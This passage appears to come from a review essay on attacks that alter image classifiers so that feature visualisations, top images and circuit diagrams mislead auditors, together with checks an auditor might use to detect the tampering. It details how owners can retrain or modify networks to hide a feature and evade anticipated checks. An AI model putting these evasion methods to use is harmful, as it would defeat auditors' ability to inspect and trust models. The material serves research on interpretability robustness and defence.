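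The description "minor modification" fits conv5 better than conv4, where most pairs of photographs had swapped places. Both findings can be true because the attribution score is an absolute value, so it measures how much a kernel matters but not whether it raises or lowers the response. Many small changes in the weights can also reorder the photographs without changing which kernels matter most.

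### CircuitBreaker

Since ProxPulse left the circuits largely intact, Nanfack and colleagues designed a second attack, CircuitBreaker, aimed at the circuits themselves. The unit at the end of the circuit, called its head, should keep its visualisation and its behaviour, while the diagram of how the network computes it should change. The manipulation loss for a head j has two terms:

M(θ) = ℓⱼ(x* + ε) + β · Σ max(S(k̂) − S(k), 0).

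The first term is the ProxPulse loss, except that the target x* is now the head's own original synthetic image. This term keeps that image's activation high, so the visualisation stays roughly the same. In the second term, S is the attribution score, k̂ is a kernel that ranked near the top of the original circuit, k is any other kernel in the same layer, and the sum runs over training images and all earlier layers. If k̂ scores 0.8 and k scores 0.3, the pair adds 0.5 to the sum. If k̂ scores no higher than k, the pair adds nothing. The attack pushed down the 50 highest-ranked channels in each earlier layer, with β set to 0.01.

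Nanfack and colleagues attacked ten heads in each of AlexNet's conv3, conv4 and conv5, one head at a time, and drew the circuits at a sparsity of 0.6. One head, channel 2 of conv5, responds to round objects with a vertical axis. Its original circuit contained channels for circular contours and one for the axis. After the attack, few of the original channels remained in the diagram, and circular patterns were even more prominent. The head's own picture had changed somewhat but kept its round outline. They judge that both diagrams look plausible, so an auditor who saw only the second would have no obvious reason to doubt it.

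They assessed the attack with four tests:

- **Behaviour of the head.** They compared the responses of the pruned circuits with those of the original, unpruned head. The altered circuits did as well as the unaltered ones, especially with more than half of the kernels in place.
- **Accuracy.** The retrained networks stayed close to the original 56.52 per cent on ImageNet.
- **Ranking of the kernels.** The attribution scores were only weakly correlated with the original ones, except in the head's own layer. In the abstract of the 2026 version, Nanfack and colleagues put the correlation at about 0.6, down from nearly perfect.
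- **Pictures in the circuit.** A ratio of CLIP similarities tested whether new channels had simply taken over the pictures of the old ones. Most values were below 1, which suggests that the pictures in the circuit really had changed.

If 0.6 is a Kendall correlation, as in the paper's other comparisons of rankings, about 80 per cent of kernel pairs kept their order. The attack mainly has to move the top-ranked kernels, because the diagram shows only those.

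For each channel in the new circuit, the ratio in the fourth test divides the highest similarity between the channel's new picture and any old picture from the same layer by the similarity between the channel's own new and old pictures. Read literally, the ratio could never fall below 1, because the channel's own old picture is among the candidates. Values below 1 make sense if the candidates come only from the original circuit. But then the head's only candidate is its own old picture, so its ratio is 1 however much its picture has changed. The ratio therefore can't show that the head's visualisation hardly changed, although Nanfack and colleagues cite it as evidence of this. The pictures themselves are better evidence, and in the cases shown they kept some likeness to the old ones.

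Pruning undid ProxPulse but does not undo CircuitBreaker. The circuits looked just as different at other sparsities, which is unsurprising because the attack changes the scores that decide what pruning removes. On a ResNet-50, the channels leading to the attacked head also changed almost entirely.

Nanfack and colleagues describe their attack as less effective when it had to change many circuits at once than when they attacked circuits separately. When they attacked the first 30 channels of conv4 together, accuracy fell to 55.83 per cent. The heads still behaved as before at moderate sparsity, but the Kendall correlation of the scores stayed at about 0.6. Of the two circuits they show, one changed in places and the other barely changed. An owner who wants to disguise one suspicious unit therefore has an easier task than one who doesn't know which of a layer's 256 channels the auditor will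 examine.

### Two plausible circuits for one unit

The new diagram can be accurate even though it differs from the old one, because the two describe different networks. CircuitBreaker lowers the attribution scores by changing the weights that produce them. If the scores are right, the owner has made the network compute the head's response mainly through other kernels, and the new circuit correctly identifies them. The pictures at its nodes could still be misleading.

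The diagram would be deceptive if the old kernels still performed the computation despite their low scores. This is possible because the score measures the effect of changing a weight very slightly, not of removing it. Suppose a unit responds with the larger of two signals, 1.0 and 0.99. Only the first signal receives any score, yet removing either one alone would barely change the response. An owner could exploit such redundancy to hide a connection that takes over when needed.

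The published tests do not distinguish these cases. The altered circuits reproduce the head's response, but they still contain 60 per cent of the relevant kernels. An old kernel that drops from third place to hundredth disappears from a diagram of the four strongest channels, but it may remain in the circuit and contribute to the response. Distinguishing the cases would require removing the old circuit's top kernels from the retrained network and measuring how much the head's response changes.

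Nanfack and colleagues conclude that circuit-based interpretations lack uniqueness and stability. Work on unmodified networks supports the claim about uniqueness. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They tried every possible circuit and found 85 that reproduced the network's answers perfectly. They found 3,209 in the final layers of a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones.

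These are toy problems, and the number of valid explanations fell when Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logical functions at once (up to four). A large image classifier uses its neurons for many tasks, so it might have fewer spare circuits per task. But the number of valid explanations also rose steeply with the size of the network.

Some evidence comes from larger models, though they are language models. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected groups of 12 neurons that could change a model's answer to a question, and tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In one model, the whole group changed the answer to 10 questions, and for 3 of these, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it too. The same was true for 7 of 10 questions in a second model and 7 of 8 in a third. This support is only indirect, because changing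 an answer is easier than reproducing a unit's whole response.

Researchers disagree about whether such alternative circuits are interchangeable. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports circuits in language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters that differ in structure but perform the same function. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in the analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not interchangeable. If the first result holds for image models, a changed circuit diagram may matter little, because it shows different components performing the same function. If the second holds, a model's owner could pick the most flattering circuit without modifying the network.

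Making circuit discovery more stable would address only part of this problem. *Certified Circuits* (2026) keeps only components that its procedure selects reliably. Over 40 runs on ImageNet, any two circuits for the same class shared more than 95 per cent of their combined components, even for the least stable classes. But those runs all analysed one fixed network, and after an attack like CircuitBreaker, a stable procedure could return the rearranged circuit every time.

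Uniqueness matters more for some uses than for others. Méloux and colleagues point out that several valid explanations may be acceptable if each predicts what the network does and helps people control it. But an auditor often needs to establish that a decision does not depend on something, such as gender. A circuit that reproduces a unit's response without using gender does not establish this, because the full network may still use gender through connections the circuit leaves out.

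## What stays the same in the altered model

The claim that an altered model behaves as before can mean that its accuracy is the same, that its output for each picture is the same, that the explained unit responds to each picture as before, or that the internal representation is the same, meaning that every unit in the network responds as before. Unchanged accuracy guarantees none of the other three. Even identical outputs do not guarantee that each unit responds as before, because two channels can swap places without affecting the output.

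### Accuracy

The table lists the main attacks. "Silent units" are the filters that Geirhos and colleagues added to a ResNet-50. The activations of these filters stay at or near zero for photographs.

| Attack and network | What was meant to keep behaviour the same | Accuracy before and after (%) | Evidence about the explained units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling circuit, all output units of Inception-V1 | The original network still processes photographs | 69.146 → 68.744 | Same by design, if the circuit recognises the photograph as one |
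| Silent units, one layer of ResNet-50 | The original filters remain in place | No change | Same by design for photographs |
| Push-down, AlexNet conv5 | Loss on class probabilities | 56.5 → 56.2 | Kendall correlation 0.530 |
| Push-up, AlexNet conv5 | Loss on class probabilities | 56.5 → 56.3 | Kendall correlation 0.654 |
| Gender balancing, 200 neurons of AlexNet | Loss on class probabilities | 56.45 → 56.56 | Responses to the two gender groups became more alike |
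| ProxPulse, AlexNet conv5 | Loss on class probabilities | 56.5 → 56.0 | Kendall correlation 0.746 |
| ProxPulse, AlexNet conv4 | Loss on class probabilities | 56.5 → 55.7 | Kendall correlation −0.276 |
| ProxPulse, early layer of ResNet-50 | Loss on class probabilities | 80.3 → 79.6 | Kendall correlation −0.377 |
| CircuitBreaker, 30 channels of AlexNet conv4 | Loss on class probabilities | 56.52 → 55.83 | Pruned circuits still reproduce the original responses well |
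| Gradient Slingshots, one output unit of ResNet-50 | Loss on the output layer's activations | 76.13 → 75.13 | AUROC 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Gradient Slingshots, one output unit of ViT-L/32 | Loss on the output layer's activations | 76.97 → 76.06 | AUROC 1.00 → 0.99 |
| Gradient Slingshots, rifle feature of a weapon detector | Loss on the feature's own response | 99.30 → 98.04 (weapons other than rifles) | AUROC 1.00 → 1.00 |

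No ImageNet classifier in the table lost more than one percentage point of accuracy, but the attacks can't be ranked by these losses because their tasks differ so much. Geirhos and colleagues changed the visualisation of every output unit of Inception-V1, and accuracy fell by 0.4 points. Bareeva and colleagues changed the visualisation of a single output unit, and accuracy fell by a full point. The loss was similar when they attacked other output units of the same network one at a time, with accuracy at 75.15 per cent after the attack on the goldfish unit and 75.56 per cent after the attack on the rooster unit. They did not test how much accuracy would fall if they disguised many units at once.

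The two retrained ResNet-50s also started from different weights. For Gradient Slingshots, Bareeva and colleagues used the first version of the ImageNet weights in the torchvision software library, which scores 76.13 per cent. Nanfack and colleagues report a starting accuracy of 80.3 per cent for ProxPulse without naming the version, so they must have used another set, probably the library's newer one. The 79.6 per cent accuracy after ProxPulse therefore does not show that it preserved more than Gradient Slingshots did. The losses are more comparable, at 0.7 points for ProxPulse and 1.0 point for Gradient Slingshots, although ProxPulse changed a whole early layer and Gradient Slingshots changed one output unit.

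### Individual outputs

Accuracy measures only the total share of correct predictions, so new mistakes and newly corrected ones cancel out. After the gender-balancing attack, AlexNet's accuracy rose by 0.11 points, so on ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs the retrained network got at least 55 right that the original had got wrong. The ResNet-50 after Gradient Slingshots must have got at least 500 photographs wrong that it used to get right. The true number of changed predictions could be several times higher in both cases. The share of photographs on which the original and altered networks agree would show how many predictions changed, but the published comparisons rely on accuracy instead.

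Judging by the accuracy figures, the fooling circuit probably leaves the network's output identical for more than 99 photographs in 100 and makes it completely wrong for the rest. If the circuit's classifier mistakes a photograph for a synthetic image, every output unit passes on the response of some other unit, and the network will almost certainly name the wrong class. Top-1 accuracy fell from 69.146 to 68.744 per cent, and top-5 accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the right class is among the five highest scores, fell from 88.858 to 88.330. Both drops are consistent with the circuit misdirecting about 0.6 per cent of the photographs, somewhat more than the 0.34 per cent error that Geirhos and colleagues measured for the classifier on photographs kept for testing.

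Silent units come closest to preserving every output. Geirhos and colleagues set a threshold for the added filters from the strongest response they had observed to a photograph, so that ordinary pictures never switch the filters on. They report that altering the visualisations of all 512 units in a layer left top-1 accuracy, top-5 accuracy and validation loss unchanged. The loss is stronger evidence than accuracy because it depends on the probabilities and would normally reveal shifts too small to change the predicted class.

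Retraining does not guarantee that the output stays the same, because a preservation loss only discourages differences and competes with the manipulation loss. Even a small change in a total can matter, as with the weapon detector, which missed almost three times as many other weapons as before.

### The price of a stronger manipulation

An owner who retrains a model has to choose how to weight the manipulation loss against the preservation loss. Bareeva and colleagues varied the preservation weight, α, when trying to turn the visualisation of ResNet-50's wolf spider unit into a Dalmatian, and kept the other settings fixed. A lower α favours the manipulation. The table shows part of the series.

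| α | Accuracy (%) | AUROC for wolf spiders | CLIP similarity to the target | LPIPS distance from the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 76.13 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| 0.70 | 75.77 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| 0.64 | 75.13 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| 0.50 | 71.52 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| 0.40 | 66.58 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 0.20 | 21.97 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.76 |

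The attack begins to work quite suddenly as α falls. At α = 0.70 the visualisation has hardly changed, and at 0.64 it is about as close to the Dalmatian target as it gets at any α. Lowering α further reduces accuracy and brings the visualisation almost no closer to the target. At α = 0.20 the network classifies only 21.97 per cent of photographs correctly, yet its visualisation is further from the target than at 0.64 on both measures, and by LPIPS it is no closer than the original network's.

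Bareeva and colleagues suggest two reasons why the manipulation works less well when too little of the original behaviour is preserved. The unit's responses may change so much that the search gets stuck at new peaks far from the target. The network may also need its old features, such as its detectors for spotted fur, to build the new picture. If so, an owner of a large network has little incentive to damage it, because the setting that hides the feature best is close to the one that preserves accuracy best.

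This pattern does not hold for every network. In the six-layer digit classifier, the LPIPS distance from the target fell from 0.11 to 0.03 as accuracy fell from 98.98 to 52.52 per cent, so the owner could get a better copy by giving up accuracy. The digit results are also erratic, with structural similarity to the target at 0.76 for α = 0.7, 0.07 for α = 0.5 and 0.62 for α = 0.2. The published standard deviations cover repeated searches in one retrained network, not repeated retraining, so they do not show how much of this variation is due to chance.

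The accuracy figures are less exact for some of the smaller networks. The ResNet-18 trained on TinyImageNet scored 71.89 per cent before the attack and 71.40 per cent afterwards. Every figure for the retrained versions of this network is a multiple of 0.1 per cent, which suggests that they were measured on about 1,000 photographs. With a sample that small, chance alone can easily shift the result by a percentage point or more.

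### Wide networks lose less

How much the modification harms the network also depends on the network's size. Bareeva and colleagues trained 16 VGG-type networks on CIFAR-10, combining four depths (11 to 19 layers in the standard naming) with four widths (8 to 64 channels in the first layer, with later layers scaled to match). They then retrained each one so that the visualisation of its cat unit would show a goldfish.

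The narrowest and shallowest network lost 50.84 percentage points of accuracy. At the same depth, the widest network lost 4.93 points, and the two deepest networks of that width lost 2.23 and 2.29. Greater depth also reduced the loss, but less consistently. The wide networks also reproduced the goldfish better. At the shallowest depth, the LPIPS distance fell from 0.17 in the narrowest network to 0.03 in the widest. A wider network presumably has more spare capacity to store the target.

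An owner could lose less accuracy than these networks did. All 16 used α = 0.01, which gives the manipulation loss 99 times the weight of the preservation loss. The VGG-9 in Bareeva and colleagues' main experiment has the same design as the shallowest of the widest networks, but it lost only 1.2 points with α = 0.025 and the word "FAKE" as the target. The 16-network experiment is therefore better evidence for the trend than for any single figure. An owner of a narrow network could keep more accuracy by raising α, though the visualisation might then look less like the target goldfish.

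### A rival's test of ProxPulse

Bareeva and colleagues also ran ProxPulse on their own test case, the wolf spider unit with the Dalmatian as its target. Accuracy fell from 76.13 to 58.51 per cent with the settings that Nanfack and colleagues had published, and to 69.03 per cent with a much smaller weight on the manipulation. Neither version produced an image of a Dalmatian. CLIP similarity to the target was 0.54 with the published settings and 0.53 with the smaller weight, compared with 0.53 for the original network. With the published weight, the image was slightly closer than before to the description "an image of a wolf spider". Gradient Slingshots lowered accuracy by one point and raised the similarity to the target to 0.69.

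The result supports Bareeva and colleagues' theoretical objection. ProxPulse creates a region of high activation around the target, but nothing connects that region to the search's starting point, so the search may never reach it.

However, a competing team ran this test, on a task that suited their own method. Nanfack and colleagues designed ProxPulse for the channels of convolutional layers, whereas the wolf spider unit is an output neuron. If a channel deep inside the network responds strongly to a Dalmatian, later layers can compensate, but no layers follow an output neuron. If the wolf spider neuron responds very strongly to a Dalmatian, the network classifies the dog as a spider, so the two losses conflict directly. The test also seems to have used a single target image, whereas Nanfack and colleagues had used two.

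The learning rate may also have contributed. The published rate for ProxPulse is 0.0001, a hundred times the rate that Bareeva and colleagues used for their own attack on this network. A control run with no manipulation loss would have shown how much accuracy the retraining alone removed. But the rate cannot be the whole explanation, because ProxPulse lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points when Nanfack and colleagues applied it to an early layer of their ResNet-50. The comparison shows that ProxPulse is a poor tool for disguising an output neuron, but it does not contradict the small losses measured on convolutional layers.

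### Pictures unlike the training data

Users will also give the model images that do not resemble ImageNet photographs, such as sketches, medical scans or blurred pictures. An altered model could keep its accuracy on the standard test set and still behave differently on these out-of-distribution inputs. The fooling circuit is an obvious candidate for this failure because its classifier learned to separate ImageNet photographs from images produced during the search for a visualisation, and a drawing or a noisy scan belongs to neither group. Geirhos and colleagues report evidence that neither the fooling circuit nor the silent units change the model's behaviour on such inputs.

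The evidence for retrained networks is weaker. The ImageNet accuracy figures for ProxPulse and Gradient Slingshots come from the dataset's own validation photographs, and the preservation losses also use similar images. For the ResNet-50, Bareeva and colleagues used photographs from only 64 classes, so the validation figure at least shows that accuracy on the other 936 classes did not collapse.

Gradient Slingshots reshapes the unit's response along straight lines from the starting point of the search, which is close to plain grey, to the target. In the coordinates that the search uses, a point halfway along such a line is the target photograph with its contrast reduced. Retraining therefore deliberately overrides the unit's old response in the region that contains a faded picture of the same Dalmatian. This is a weakness of the attack, because fog or a bad scanner could produce a similar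 picture. It is unknown whether the network would then mistake the dog for a spider, but a test on ordinary photographs would be unlikely to reveal this error.

### The explained unit and its neighbours

Accuracy is a poor guide to whether the explained unit still works as before. In the experiment by Nanfack and colleagues, removing a channel of AlexNet lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, so a network can keep nearly all its accuracy while one unit changes drastically. Researchers therefore need to measure the unit directly, and they have used two measures that miss different kinds of change.

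AUROC measures only how well a unit ranks pictures of its class above all others. Suppose that a wolf spider unit responds most strongly to the 50 wolf spiders in ImageNet's validation set, and that retraining leaves those in place but reverses the order of the other 49,950 photographs. The AUROC is 1.00 before and after, while the Kendall correlation between the two orderings is about −0.996. Rounding can hide further changes, because a score printed as 1.00 may be as low as 0.995, which means that about 250 photographs of other things outrank the average wolf spider. An auditor who looks at the top nine images might then see no spider.

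The published results confirm that AUROC is insensitive. It was still 1.00 when accuracy had fallen to 66.58 per cent in the ResNet-50 series and to 58.51 per cent in the ProxPulse network. The unit's top 100 images also changed noticeably after the successful attack at α = 0.64, with about 72 of the original 100 remaining.

Kendall correlation has the opposite weakness, because changes at the top of the ranking barely affect it. It can also fall sharply when retraining reorders photographs that hardly activate the unit, even if the unit's role in the classifier is unchanged.

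The evidence about the rest of the network is weaker still. Fooling circuits and silent units leave the original weights in place, so the old representation survives with extra parts attached. Bareeva and colleagues say that Gradient Slingshots also preserves internal representations, but their evidence is mainly accuracy and AUROC, and they acknowledge that the effect on representations needs a fuller analysis. They also compared visualisations of ten other output units of the ResNet-50 before and after the attack. For nine of them, the average CLIP similarity to a reference image changed by at most 0.03. For the hammerhead shark, it fell from 0.95 to 0.82 and varied much more between searches. These results suggest limited side effects on other explanations, but they do not show how the hidden layers respond to photographs.

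ProxPulse can change a representation substantially with little effect on accuracy. On AlexNet's conv4, it reordered most pairs of photographs in the average channel, and the network lost only 0.8 points of accuracy.

### A false explanation or a changed neuron

To judge the method, we need to know whether the new explanation is false or the neuron has really changed, though an owner who wants to hide something may not care. If a neuron now responds most to goldfish and its explanation shows goldfish, activation maximisation has worked correctly. Bareeva and colleagues accept this standard, and argue that an attack may no longer count as manipulating the explanation alone if the feature has stopped encoding its original concept.

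By that standard, the attacks on top images are the weakest evidence against the method. The decoys that push-up moves to the top do activate the channel most, as anyone can confirm by running them through the network. An auditor could still wrongly conclude that the channel is a goldfish detector. Nanfack and colleagues report that the Kendall correlation stays above 0.5 in their examples, and infer that much of the channel's behaviour is intact. That inference is reasonable for push-up, where about 17 per cent of pairs swapped places on average.

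The defence does not apply when the correlation is low. Nanfack and colleagues introduced the score to measure how much a channel's behaviour changes. But in their later results for ProxPulse, they mark a lower correlation as a better result for the attack. They also interpret a high correlation as a sign that the attack modified the channels only slightly. The same score cannot be evidence both that an attack fooled the explanation and that it left the neuron alone. When push-down on a single channel brought the correlation to −0.03, it in effect replaced the neuron with a different one, which the new top images describe accurately. The results are most persuasive when the top images changed completely and the correlation stayed high, as with ProxPulse on conv5.

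With synthetic images, the explanation itself can be wrong, because Gradient Slingshots makes the search stop at a target that need not be the unit's maximum. In the clearest case, the visualisation of a rifle feature shows a penguin, yet the feature separates rifles from other pictures perfectly, and no penguin appears among its 100 strongest test images. The attack did make the feature slightly more sensitive to penguins. The wolf spider unit is less clear-cut. After the attack, it still ranks spiders far above most other things, but the test photograph that activates it most is of a Dalmatian, so its Dalmatian visualisation is not entirely wrong.

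With the fooling circuit, the altered feather unit still responds to feathers and not to donuts in photographs. Its peak over all possible inputs may well be the donut pattern, in which case the visualisation correctly shows a maximum. But people use these images to learn how a network handles photographs, and the explanation is false for that purpose.

An explanation can also be true of a neuron but misleading about the model. After the gender-balancing attack, the neurons' more balanced top images were at least partly accurate, but the model's decisions stayed almost as unequal as before. AUROC and Kendall correlation would not detect this because they measure a unit's responses, not its influence on the output. A more direct test would be to silence the unit in the original and altered networks and compare which decisions change. If silencing the rifle feature makes both versions of the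 weapon detector start to recognise rifles, the feature has kept its role and the penguin image hides it.

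## Detecting an altered explanation

An auditor usually receives only the altered model. Measurements such as the Kendall correlation or the loss of accuracy also require the original, which a dishonest owner has no reason to hand over. The auditor therefore needs a way to detect tampering from the altered model alone.

The table lists six checks that work without the original. Most entries in the middle columns are inferences from how the attacks work. The last column gives the published evidence.

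| Check | Attacks it should reveal | Attacks it would miss | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the top images with the synthetic visualisation | Gradient Slingshots, fooling circuit, silent units | ProxPulse, CircuitBreaker | Bareeva and colleagues tested it on Gradient Slingshots |
| Inspect the architecture | Fooling circuit, silent units | All attacks that retrain the model | Follows from the designs |
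| Prune the network and visualise the unit again | ProxPulse | CircuitBreaker | Nanfack and colleagues show it for a few AlexNet channels |
| Change the starting image or the visualisation method | Possibly Gradient Slingshots | Push-down, push-up, probably ProxPulse | One change of method, which the attack survived |
| Compare the unit's response to the synthetic image with its response to photographs | Some versions of Gradient Slingshots | ProxPulse, silent units | None |
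| Compare activations layer by layer | Unclear, because ordinary networks fail too | Altered top images | Geirhos and colleagues tested an ordinary network |

### Comparing top images with the visualisation

As a defence, Bareeva and colleagues propose looking at the images that activate a unit most. The Gradient Slingshots attack trains the unit to keep its old responses to photographs, so the photographs that activated it most before the attack should still do so afterwards. If they do not, the unit has probably lost its old function, and the attack has changed more than the explanation.

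They measured the overlap with the Jaccard similarity, the number of images in both lists divided by the number in either. For the wolf spider neuron of the ResNet-50, the top-100 lists from before and after the attack shared 72 of 128 distinct images, a similarity of 0.56. For the weapon detector's rifle feature, the similarity was 0.84, or about 91 shared images. The rifle feature's top 100 contained no gentoo penguins, and the spider neuron's contained one Dalmatian, ranked first.

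The difference between the two scores may be due more to the test photographs than to the attacks. ImageNet's validation set contains only 50 photographs of wolf spiders, so at least half of the wolf spider neuron's top 100 images showed something else before the attack. Small changes in the network can easily reorder these weaker matches. The weapon detector's test set had about 90 photographs of assault rifles, 40 from Wikimedia Commons and the rest from ImageNet.

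Both scores compare the network before and after the attack, so neither is a detection rate. An auditor would have to notice that the top images show rifles while the synthetic visualisation shows a penguin, which is hard to overlook. With the spider neuron, however, an auditor who looked only at the strongest photograph would see a Dalmatian, which seems to confirm the false visualisation. Bareeva and colleagues found in further networks that the attack can change the strongest images substantially, but that a broader sample from the top of the ranking often reveals the original concept. Looking at 100 images instead of nine is therefore an easy improvement.

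The two kinds of image can also disagree when nobody has attacked the synthetic one. After the push-up attack, one channel had mostly goldfish as its top images while its synthetic image still suggested cats. An auditor could tell from the disagreement that something was odd, but not which picture to doubt. The images can disagree in ordinary networks too, where a unit that responds to both cats and cars may have cars among its top images and a cat in its visualisation. Many standard visualisations are also hard to recognise. Bareeva and colleagues do not report how often their check would raise a false alarm.

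ProxPulse weakens the check because the same target photographs shape both kinds of image, so the two tend to agree. An auditor who viewed the whole layer would still notice that nearly all the synthetic images look alike. But an owner could avoid this by disguising only one unit, and even an attack on a whole layer need not make the synthetic images uniform. Geirhos and colleagues used the fooling circuit to shift the visualisations of Inception-V1's output units by 100 places, so that each unit showed another unit's normal image.

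The check also fails if the auditor's photographs do not include the hidden concept. Without any assault rifles in the collection, the rifle feature's top images would be the closest matches, perhaps tripods or power tools, and an auditor might dismiss them as the unrelated mix that many features produce. Synthetic visualisation is most useful for finding concepts that the dataset lacks, and for those concepts top images cannot reveal tampering. Bareeva and colleagues acknowledge that their check relies on labelled test data and may work less well on inputs unlike the training data. An auditor can inspect images without labels, but needs labels to confirm that a feature separates rifles from everything else.

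### Inspecting and pruning the network

An auditor who knows the standard design of a ResNet-50 or an Inception-V1 can go through the model's layers and look for additions. The fooling circuit's classifier and the picture-sized filter that stores an arbitrary target would both stand out. Silent units are less conspicuous. They replace a block's output y with

y + ReLU(Conv(x, Θ̄) + b),

where the new filter Θ̄ combines the block's old filter with a component orthogonal to it. The negative constant b keeps the added term at zero for photographs but lets it switch on during the search for a synthetic image. This is still an extra convolution that a standard ResNet-50 does not have.

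Inspection cannot reveal retraining, and it is reliable for other changes only when the auditor has a standard to compare with. If a company has designed its own network, an extra branch could pass for an ordinary design choice. The auditor might then look for filters that output zero for every photograph, although ordinary training can also leave some filters inactive.

Pruning may reveal that a model was altered with ProxPulse, since removing most of the kernels almost completely restored the original visualisation of one conv5 channel. An auditor could visualise a unit at several levels of pruning and distrust its visualisation if it changes greatly. However, pruning can also change the visualisation of an unaltered unit, and Nanfack and colleagues do not measure how often this would lead an auditor to suspect an unaltered model. The pruning method removes convolutional kernels, so it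 would need adapting for transformers, including the one in the weapon detector.

### Starting from a different image

Gradient Slingshots relies on the search starting close to plain grey. An auditor could start from a photograph or from much stronger noise. The published experiments do not test this. They repeat each search up to 100 times, but always draw the starting image from the distribution the attack was designed for.

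Changing the visualisation method but not the starting region may not be enough to reveal the alteration. In the one published test, which used MACO, the broccoli unit's visualisation still looked like sea lions.

Starting from a photograph has its own difficulty, because ordinary gradient ascent then tends to add noise that means nothing to a person. Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, offer a possible remedy called PullbackAscent. They treat the network at a particular image x as a linear map W(x) and carry the chosen unit's direction u back to the pixels:

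ν(x) = W(x)ᵀ u.

The method takes a step in the direction ν(x), recalculates ν(x) for the new image, and usually stops after about five steps. In a network that uses only ReLU and similar on-off operations, ν(x) is the same as the gradient. Satkiewicz and colleagues therefore soften the ReLU, but only in the backward pass, so the network's predictions do not change. A neuron with a slightly negative input, which the ReLU would block, then passes back part of the signal.

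On a ResNet-50, ten steps of gradient ascent from a photograph produced mostly noise, while PullbackAscent produced recognisable features of the chosen class. When the class was "ostrich", it added necks, eyes and beaks to photographs without ostriches.

Most photographs lie outside the tunnel that Gradient Slingshots reshapes, so the retrained unit should respond to them roughly as before. PullbackAscent might therefore draw parts of a rifle where the standard search draws a penguin. The fooling circuit's classifier would probably also classify a slightly altered photograph as a photograph and let the original unit's response through. These are plausible guesses, since Satkiewicz and colleagues worked with ordinary pretrained networks. PullbackAscent would probably help less against ProxPulse, which also changes the response to photographs. It also shows only what a unit would add to one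 photograph, so the auditor would have to try many.

### Measuring the synthetic image

An auditor can run the visualisation through the network and check whether it activates the feature as strongly as photographs do. Synthetic images usually activate a feature far more than photographs do, but Gradient Slingshots only needs the search to stop at the chosen image, even if that image activates the feature weakly. If the visualisation of a rifle feature shows a penguin and activates the feature less than photographs of rifles do, it is not the feature's maximum, and the auditor should reject it as an explanation.

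An owner could pass this comparison by making the network respond more strongly to the target than to any photograph. But a network that responds very strongly to one picture of a penguin will tend to respond strongly to similar pictures, so real penguins may rise into the top images. Something like this may have happened to the wolf spider neuron. Its target was a photograph of a Dalmatian from outside ImageNet, and an ImageNet Dalmatian rose to first place. Penguins at the top would make the false explanation look more convincing, so the auditor would still need to look further down the ranking.

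A strong response is not reassuring by itself, because ProxPulse and silent units produce one too.

Geirhos and colleagues devised a layer-by-layer check to test visualisation methods, but it is poorly suited to detecting tampering. Even an ordinary Inception-V1 fails it in most layers, so failure does not indicate an attack. Altered top images would pass automatically because they are photographs.

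The check also needs photographs of the unit's class to compare with the visualisation. For a feature inside the network, an auditor who saw a penguin would naturally choose photographs of penguins. The weapon detector's new visualisation looks so much like a real penguin that it might well pass the check, which would make the auditor more confident in a false explanation.

### An owner who knows the check

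An owner who retrains a model can add a term to the training objective for each check they expect, but the published test of the top-image check did not involve such an owner. For the weapon detector, Bareeva and colleagues included photographs of gentoo penguins as well as rifles in the preservation loss. The loss therefore penalised any increase in the feature's response to penguins, which helped keep them out of the top images and made the contrast with the visualisation obvious. The photographs for the ResNet-50 likewise included both wolf spiders and Dalmatians.

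An owner who expected the check would instead raise the response to penguins until several outranked the rifles. This might reduce the detector's accuracy only slightly, because the feature counts towards "non-weapon" and a penguin is not a weapon. An auditor could then see only penguins in the top nine images, but would probably still find rifles in the top 100. Lowering the response to rifles as well would be harder, because the feature would gradually stop detecting them and another part of the network would have to detect them instead.

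Geirhos and colleagues describe a similar adaptation of silent units. They would move b closer to zero, so that about the strongest 5 per cent of responses to photographs switched on the added filter. The top images would then change along with the synthetic one. They say that this would be easy but report no test. The change would presumably also affect the model's output for some of those photographs.

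An owner could adapt to pruning in a similar way. CircuitBreaker already trains a network to lower the attribution scores of chosen kernels, and an owner could presumably use similar training to raise the scores of the kernels that produce the false picture, so that pruning doesn't remove them.

An auditor's best protection against such an owner is to choose the photographs, the starting images and the visualisation method only after the owner has handed over the final weights. The owner must then disguise the unit against many possible searches. That should be harder than preparing for one known search, but nobody has measured how much accuracy the model would lose as a result.

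Nanfack and colleagues end by calling for defences and for more robust ways to find circuits. A limited search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no other defence tested against these attacks. The largest model on which Bareeva and colleagues report testing their check is the weapon detector, which uses the image encoder of CLIP ViT-L/14. It is unknown how well the check would work on larger vision and multimodal models.

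### Exploring without confirming

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to explore a network but not to confirm a conclusion about it. They also recommend always combining it with other methods, including top images, but warn that even this combination may be unreliable because an owner can manipulate top images too. They consider feature visualisation an unreliable tool for outside auditors such as regulators.

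An auditor who followed this advice would treat "this feature detects penguins" as a guess and test it on labelled photographs. The guess would quickly fail for the retrained weapon detector, because the feature separates gentoo penguins from other pictures only slightly better than chance. But the auditor would still not know that the feature detects rifles. An altered picture also misleads exploration, so the advice protects more against believing a false explanation than against overlooking a hidden fault. An auditor could reduce that risk by choosing which concepts to test before looking at any visualisation. For a weapon detector, a list of common weapons would include assault rifles, and testing for them directly would expose the fault without any explanation of the feature.

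Geirhos and colleagues also doubt that any method applied after training can explain a network the auditor knows nothing about. They suggest either abandoning activation maximisation or building networks with an enforced structure, such as more nearly linear units. An auditor can treat any model's visualisations as guesses, but only a developer can build in structure, so a regulator would have to require it. If the architecture guaranteed the structure, the owner could not remove it by retraining, and the auditor could verify it by inspection. However, under the theorems, even convex units are too unpredictable for a guarantee, and an image classifier made only of units simple enough for one would probably be of little use.
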